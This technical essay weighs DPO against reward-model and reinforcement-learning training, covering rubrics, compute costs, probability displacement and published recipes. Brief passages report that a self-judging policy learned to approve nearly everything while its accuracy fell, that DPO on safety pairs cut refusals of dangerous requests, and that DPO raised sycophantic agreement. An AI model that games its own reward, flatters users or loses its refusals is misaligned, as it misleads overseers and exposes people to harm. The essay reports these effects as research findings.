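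Model-written rubrics also miss criteria that experts include. Liu and Wang compared the two kinds of rubric on the same prompts, and the best generator matched only 31 percent of the experts' criteria on chat prompts and 47 percent on instruction-following prompts. Experts may differ among themselves, so not every unmatched criterion is a mistake. But a policy gets no direct reward for meeting a requirement that the rubric omits. According to Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, rubrics that a model writes without outside sources tend to emphasise general qualities such as clarity and coherence and neglect the specialist knowledge a task needs. To address this, they have a model search for facts and common errors before it writes the criteria.

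Training a rubric generator to predict preferences doesn't necessarily solve this. Liu and Wang rewarded theirs for rubrics that ranked the preferred response higher, and its average accuracy on preference benchmarks rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent. But the share of the experts' criteria that its rubrics matched fell to 27 percent on chat and 39 percent on instructions. The rubrics replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy.

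A reward can be wrong even when its criterion is exact. For a prompt that required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, one response had 16 and the other had 13. The Rubric-ARM judge, which could only read the text, preferred the response with 13 in every trial. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose correctly each time.

When the policy judges its own outputs and training updates both roles, the reward can become meaningless. Dash and colleagues found that such a model learned to approve almost everything. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. Extra training on correct verdicts and a penalty for excessive approval reduced the problem. Motwani and colleagues avoid it by keeping the judge frozen.

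### Whether a rubric defines quality

A rubric can nearly define some requirements. A response about the acidic patient either recommends about 150 mEq or doesn't, and a program can count words. If a task had only requirements like these, a developer could write down its reward, and the argument that the reward is hard to define wouldn't apply.

A rubric does not fully define a good story, because scripts that satisfy the same criteria can still differ in quality. When Tian and colleagues replaced criteria that all eight scripts had satisfied with criteria based on flaws, the new criteria distinguished between the scripts about 78 percent of the time. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, overall quality fell while the score on a single criterion rose. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge weighed the criteria itself instead of following a fixed formula, so the reward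 still depended partly on the judge's own assessment of quality.

The rubrics for creative work also depend on comparisons. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains models to write long stories, took three of its criteria from differences between human and machine-written stories, including one that penalises predictable plots and clichés. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives a model stories scored by both an expert and a weaker grader, and the model writes a rubric that brings the weaker grader's relative scores closer to the expert's. The rubric approximates the expert's judgment in a form that a machine can apply with few resources.

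A rubric only approximates people's judgment, but the human evaluations show that it can still be good enough to train on. A developer can also read a rubric, notice that it rewards claims of compliance or leaves out the plot, and change it, which is harder to do with a reward stored in a network's weights. DPO approximates people's judgment too, through a limited set of pairs, but its approximation is harder to inspect. For example, a developer can see that OpenAI's brand-voice rubric counts an emoji as a sign of enthusiasm, but would have to read many of a DPO model's answers to discover that it had learned the same rule.

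## What is simpler about direct training, and what developers use

The other claim for DPO is that it is simpler than two-stage training. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one training run on the preference pairs. Lambert writes its loss in four lines of code.

### Counting the parts

The table compares four ways of training a policy after supervised fine-tuning. It includes GRPO with a program that checks answers because many developers now use this form of reinforcement learning.

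| | PPO with a learned reward | GRPO with a checking program | Plain DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Reward model, then policy | Policy | Policy | Usually reward model, then policy |
| Networks in memory | Policy, reference, reward model, value function | Policy, sometimes reference | Policy and reference, or policy alone | Policy, reference, reward model |
| New responses during training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
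| Settings beyond ordinary fine-tuning | KL weight, sampling, limits on each update, value function | Group size, sampling, limits on each update | β | β, sampling, how often to refresh responses |

If each network has seven billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, PPO's four networks fill 56 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory that training needs. DPO's two networks fill 28 gigabytes, and a developer can halve that because the preference pairs never change. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes calculating the reference model's probabilities for every pair before the first update, after which training needs only the policy. The loss uses one stored number per response, so 200,000 pairs need only 400,000 numbers. PPO can't do this because its reference model has to score responses that the policy writes during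 training.

PPO can need a reward model even when a program supplies the rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe in which developers used PPO to train models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and initialized the value function from a reward model.

GRPO removes much of this difference. It has no value function, and it needs a reward model or a judge only on tasks that no program can check. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, also dropped the KL penalty, and with it the reference model. Their reinforcement learning therefore needed only one network, as DPO does when the reference model's probabilities are stored.

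Avoiding sampling is the larger advantage of direct training. When Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters, to follow instructions, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every step. This came to about 717,000 responses over 1,400 steps, each up to 16,384 tokens long. Sixteen processors generated text and eight updated the policy. The researchers had to send the new weights to the generating processors after every update, and to correct for small differences between the probabilities that the two groups calculated. Every earlier stage, including DPO, had run in their pretraining software, but reinforcement learning needed a separate system.

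*GAW-PO* (2026) reports that one DPO run on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with about 209,000 response pairs takes around 40 GPU-hours. DPO doesn't generate responses during training. They still have to be generated beforehand, but only once, and a developer can reuse them in every later run.

*WildTrace* (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with both DPO and GRPO, and reports about the same number of settings for each. For DPO, it lists the number of passes over the data, the batch size, the maximum length, the learning rate with its schedule and warm-up, and β. For GRPO, it lists the number of steps, the number of batches per update, the learning rate, the group size, the sampling temperature and two limits on how far an update can change a token's probability. But any fine-tuning run has all of DPO's settings except β, so a developer who has done supervised fine-tuning has only one new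 setting to learn.

DPO has few settings, but they can be hard to choose. Lambert recalls that researchers took from May until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. In *WildTrace*, the learning rate for DPO was one eightieth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared two even lower rates for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama.

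### A simple procedure built on the same theory

DPO is therefore simpler to run, but its loss is harder to explain. In two-stage training, a developer learns a score from people's choices, then trains the model to score well without drifting too far. The DPO loss is derived from the KL-penalised objective, the formula for that objective's optimal policy and the Bradley–Terry model, and a developer needs to understand all three to know what β does. DPO also keeps their assumptions, so it has the same difficulties with cyclical preferences as a reward model, except that the faulty score is now inside the policy.

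Developers have also changed the loss in ways that weaken its link to the theory. In the length-normalised version, a response's log-ratio is divided by its number of tokens, $|y|$. Suppose the policy is optimal for a reward $r$. Then its normalised score is

$$\frac{\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y)}{|y|} = \frac{r(x,y)}{|y|} - \frac{\beta\log Z(x)}{|y|}.$$

In plain DPO, the term with $Z$ is the same for both responses and cancels. Here it cancels only if the responses have the same length. For other pairs, the loss does not correspond exactly to the objective that DPO shares with two-stage training.

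*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used length-normalised DPO because length alone would otherwise have distinguished the chosen from the rejected response in 447 of the pairs. Normalising by length also changes the meaning of β. Researchers have trained OLMo models with length-normalised DPO at β = 5, a value that would keep the policy close to the reference model in plain DPO. For a 500-token response, dividing by length leaves a weight of only 0.01 on the total log-ratio, so the policy can move much further than it would at the same β in plain DPO.

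### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Tajwar and colleagues saw the chosen responses lose probability during DPO training and thought that a larger model's greater capacity might prevent it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it happens even when a model trains on a single prompt whose two answers are one token each.

Their explanation starts with how a language model chooses a token. The model compares the hidden representation of the text so far, $h$, with a vector $W_z$ for each possible next token $z$. The inner product of the two is the token's raw score, and the scores determine the probabilities. To simplify the analysis, Razin and colleagues treat $h$ as something that training can change directly. A DPO step then moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the token vectors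 stay fixed, the score of every token changes by

$$\Delta s(z) = \eta\,\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the total distance moved. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. The small remaining difference may point towards a third token.

Suppose people prefer "No" to "Never". Each token's vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), which means more agreement and less emphasis. A step of (1, −1) changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. With $\beta = 1$, training proceeds as follows.

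| Distance moved | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Never" | Probability of "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.033 | 0.202 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.007 | 0.538 | 0.127 |
| 1.5 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.840 | 0.049 |

The loss falls steadily because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never". But "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both, and the model ends up giving the opposite of the preferred answer. A developer who watched only the loss would think training was going well.

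Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten prompts, while "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect is sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes".

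In their safety experiment, the harmful kind made two models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, a judge model marked which were refusals, and the pairs favoured refusals. Since the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs, and in those pairs a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on this data, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The pairs came from the models' own responses, so fresh data alone doesn't prevent the problem.

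To predict which pairs cause it, the researchers add up the hidden representations at all positions of a response. With $H_w$ for the chosen response's total and $H_l$ for the rejected one's, their measure of similarity is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

When a model was trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability the higher this score was, and gained probability when it was low. The number of characters that differed between the two responses didn't predict the effect.

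Keeping only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that the fall returned, so filtering means discarding at least 85 percent of the pairs. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards making the chosen response more probable, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen responses stayed about as probable as under the reference model, while each token of the rejected responses became about 1.2 million times less probable on average.

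Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so the lost probability may often go to equally good answers. The risk is greater when the two responses in a pair are very similar, as they may be when a labeller chooses between two polite replies that differ only in tone.

### Other costs of leaving out the reward model

The data also have to suit the model. OpenAI advises customers to run supervised fine-tuning on some of their preferred responses before DPO, so DPO often requires an extra training stage. Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, needed a more specific change. In this kind of model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. When Liu and colleagues first ran DPO on Instella-MoE, using a recipe that had worked on an ordinary model, the loss converged but the model did worse on benchmarks than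 before.

They traced the problem to the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, which they had set for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. With these mechanisms on, the router's first choice of expert changed for 54 percent of tokens during DPO. Turning them off reduced this to 5 percent, and DPO then improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning. The problem did not show up in the DPO loss.

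When DPO performs poorly, a developer can choose from a long list of variants, and *GAW-PO*, from October 2026, adds another that gives tokens different weights. Many variants have their own settings. SimPO has a target margin, and offset DPO requires the chosen response to win by a margin that depends on how strong the preference is. Choosing among the variants takes up some of the effort that DPO saves. The developers of Tulu 3 tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the length-normalised version beat the model they started from. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, which agrees with the comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues and by Li.

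The most lasting drawback of DPO is that it produces no separate reward model. A developer with a reward model can inspect the answers it scores highest, and can use it to pick the best of several answers, label new data or train the next policy. Its scores are also easy to combine with other signals. In the PPO runs for Tulu 3, for example, the developers gave every response that didn't end properly a reward of −10. With DPO, a developer has to turn such a rule into preference pairs or work it into the loss, as Park and colleagues did for length.

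The policy and the reference model together can still score any response, using the implicit reward. This reward takes two large networks to calculate, changes whenever the policy trains further, and ranks reworded answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. These drawbacks may not matter for a single product with a fixed style, but they matter more to a developer who expects to train many models on the same preferences.

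### Published recipes

According to Lambert, DPO began to spread in October 2023, when a small model called Zephyr-β was trained with it. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tulu 2 and 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. The table shows where preference training fits in some later recipes. The entries for SmolLM3 and LFM2 come from Lambert's lecture.

| Model | Date | Stages after pretraining | Preference pairs |
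|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | Labelled by a strong model, some responses from the model in training |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | Supervised, DPO | Strong model against weak model |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | DPO, reinforcement learning | Partly refreshed during training |
| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | Strong model against weak model |
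| Ministral 3 Instruct | January 2026 | Supervised, online DPO | Model's own responses, ranked by a reward model |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | January 2026 | Supervised, GRPO, online DPO | Model's own responses, ranked by a reward model |
| Olmo Hybrid | April 2026 | Supervised, DPO | Olmo 3's pairs |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | Supervised, DPO, GRPO, distillation | Olmo 3's pairs |

In most of these recipes, DPO supplements reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE first use DPO on a broad mixture of prompts, then reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks. Liu and colleagues limited reinforcement learning to instruction following because their DPO model was already strong in maths and general reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions better but did worse at maths and reasoning, so they trained a final model to imitate it on instructions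 and the DPO model on everything else.

*Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, puts preference training last. Its developers use online DPO with a separate reward model that reads both responses to a prompt and estimates the probability $p$ that people would prefer the first. The loss uses this probability instead of a simple choice:

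$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. At $p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, so training has no reason to push the two responses further apart. The developers also mark any response that gets stuck in an endless loop as the loser. They report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO or supervised fine-tuning alone.

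The reasoning versions of Ministral 3 had already gone through reinforcement learning on maths and code, and then on general chat with rubrics. They still lagged in conversation, and online DPO substantially raised the 14- and 8-billion-parameter models' scores on every chat benchmark the developers tested. The smallest model didn't improve significantly on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. Of these recipes, this one comes closest to using a DPO loss for a subjective goal. But it relies on a reward model and fresh responses, so it loses most of plain DPO's simplicity, and the developers didn't compare it with another round of reinforcement learning.

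### Learning from strong and weak answers

The developers of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, built its preference pairs without judging individual answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on this open model family, every chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that a model learns more from the difference in quality between two responses than from the quality of either one. Lambert notes that the developers of SmolLM3 independently chose the same pairing.

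The Olmo team tried direct training because further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse, which they took as a sign that the model had little left to learn by imitation. Pairing the same responses with worse ones made them useful again. The team built 200,000 such pairs from prompts on chat, maths, code, science and safety, and trained on them for one pass. They tested several learning rates and amounts of data, because stopping early was important.

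The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. The average covers all 17 scores the Olmo team reports for this model.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
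| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general questions) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Average of 17 scores | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores and lowered six. Its largest gains were in programming and in general questions, where a model judges the answers, so they weren't limited to subjective tasks. Reinforcement learning gained most on following explicit instructions, which a program can check. It came after DPO, so the table doesn't show how either stage would have done alone.

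The method doesn't carry over easily to every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on pairs from five different combinations of a strong and a weak model. On average, the five combinations raised the model's mean score on seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 points for an existing mixture of preference data. The combination that Olmo 3 used, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, raised the score by only 0.17 points. A mixture drawn from many models may contain kinds of differences between responses that a single combination lacks.

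DPO can also learn differences between the strong and weak models that have nothing to do with quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Unlike the DPO data for Olmo 3 Think, the data for this stage included 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, along with 125,000 from the strong and weak models. Training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. With a separate reward model, the developers could have compared its scores for agreeing and disagreeing answers before training the policy, whereas with DPO they could have checked the implicit reward only after the policy had learned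 it.

### What adoption shows

Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, judges methods like DPO to be "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, citing comparisons by Xu, Ivison, Tajwar and their colleagues. Lambert still thinks most practitioners should start with DPO on model-labelled preference data, because it is easy to implement and performs well. DPO runs are also quick, so developers can test many versions of the data, and the data usually matters more than the algorithm. In a lecture, Lambert calls DPO a path to a good model but not to the best one, and suggests that it works particularly well in recipes like Olmo's, which learn from the outputs of many other models. Lambert thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

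Published recipes support the first half of this judgment better than the second. They show that DPO can improve a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, at a cost small teams can afford. They don't show what a reward model trained on the same pairs would have achieved, because developers who report gains after each stage have usually run only one sequence of stages. The recipes also aren't independent, since *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused Olmo 3's preference data unchanged, as did Liu and colleagues for Instella-MoE. Three of the models in the table therefore partly repeat a single choice. DPO's rarity among the largest laboratories is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect their greater resources, their secrecy about training or a real difference in quality.

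Commercial availability is even weaker evidence of quality. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform, but the closure covers supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning as well as DPO, so it isn't a judgment on DPO. Since May 7, 2026, OpenAI has barred organisations that had never used the platform, and on July 2 it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027.

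Customers who followed OpenAI's advice to use DPO for tone and style can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI shuts down the models they started from. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini, the model in its brand-voice example, on January 14, 2027. Customers can't move the trained weights elsewhere, but they can keep the preference pairs and use them to train an open model with DPO or to fit a reward model.
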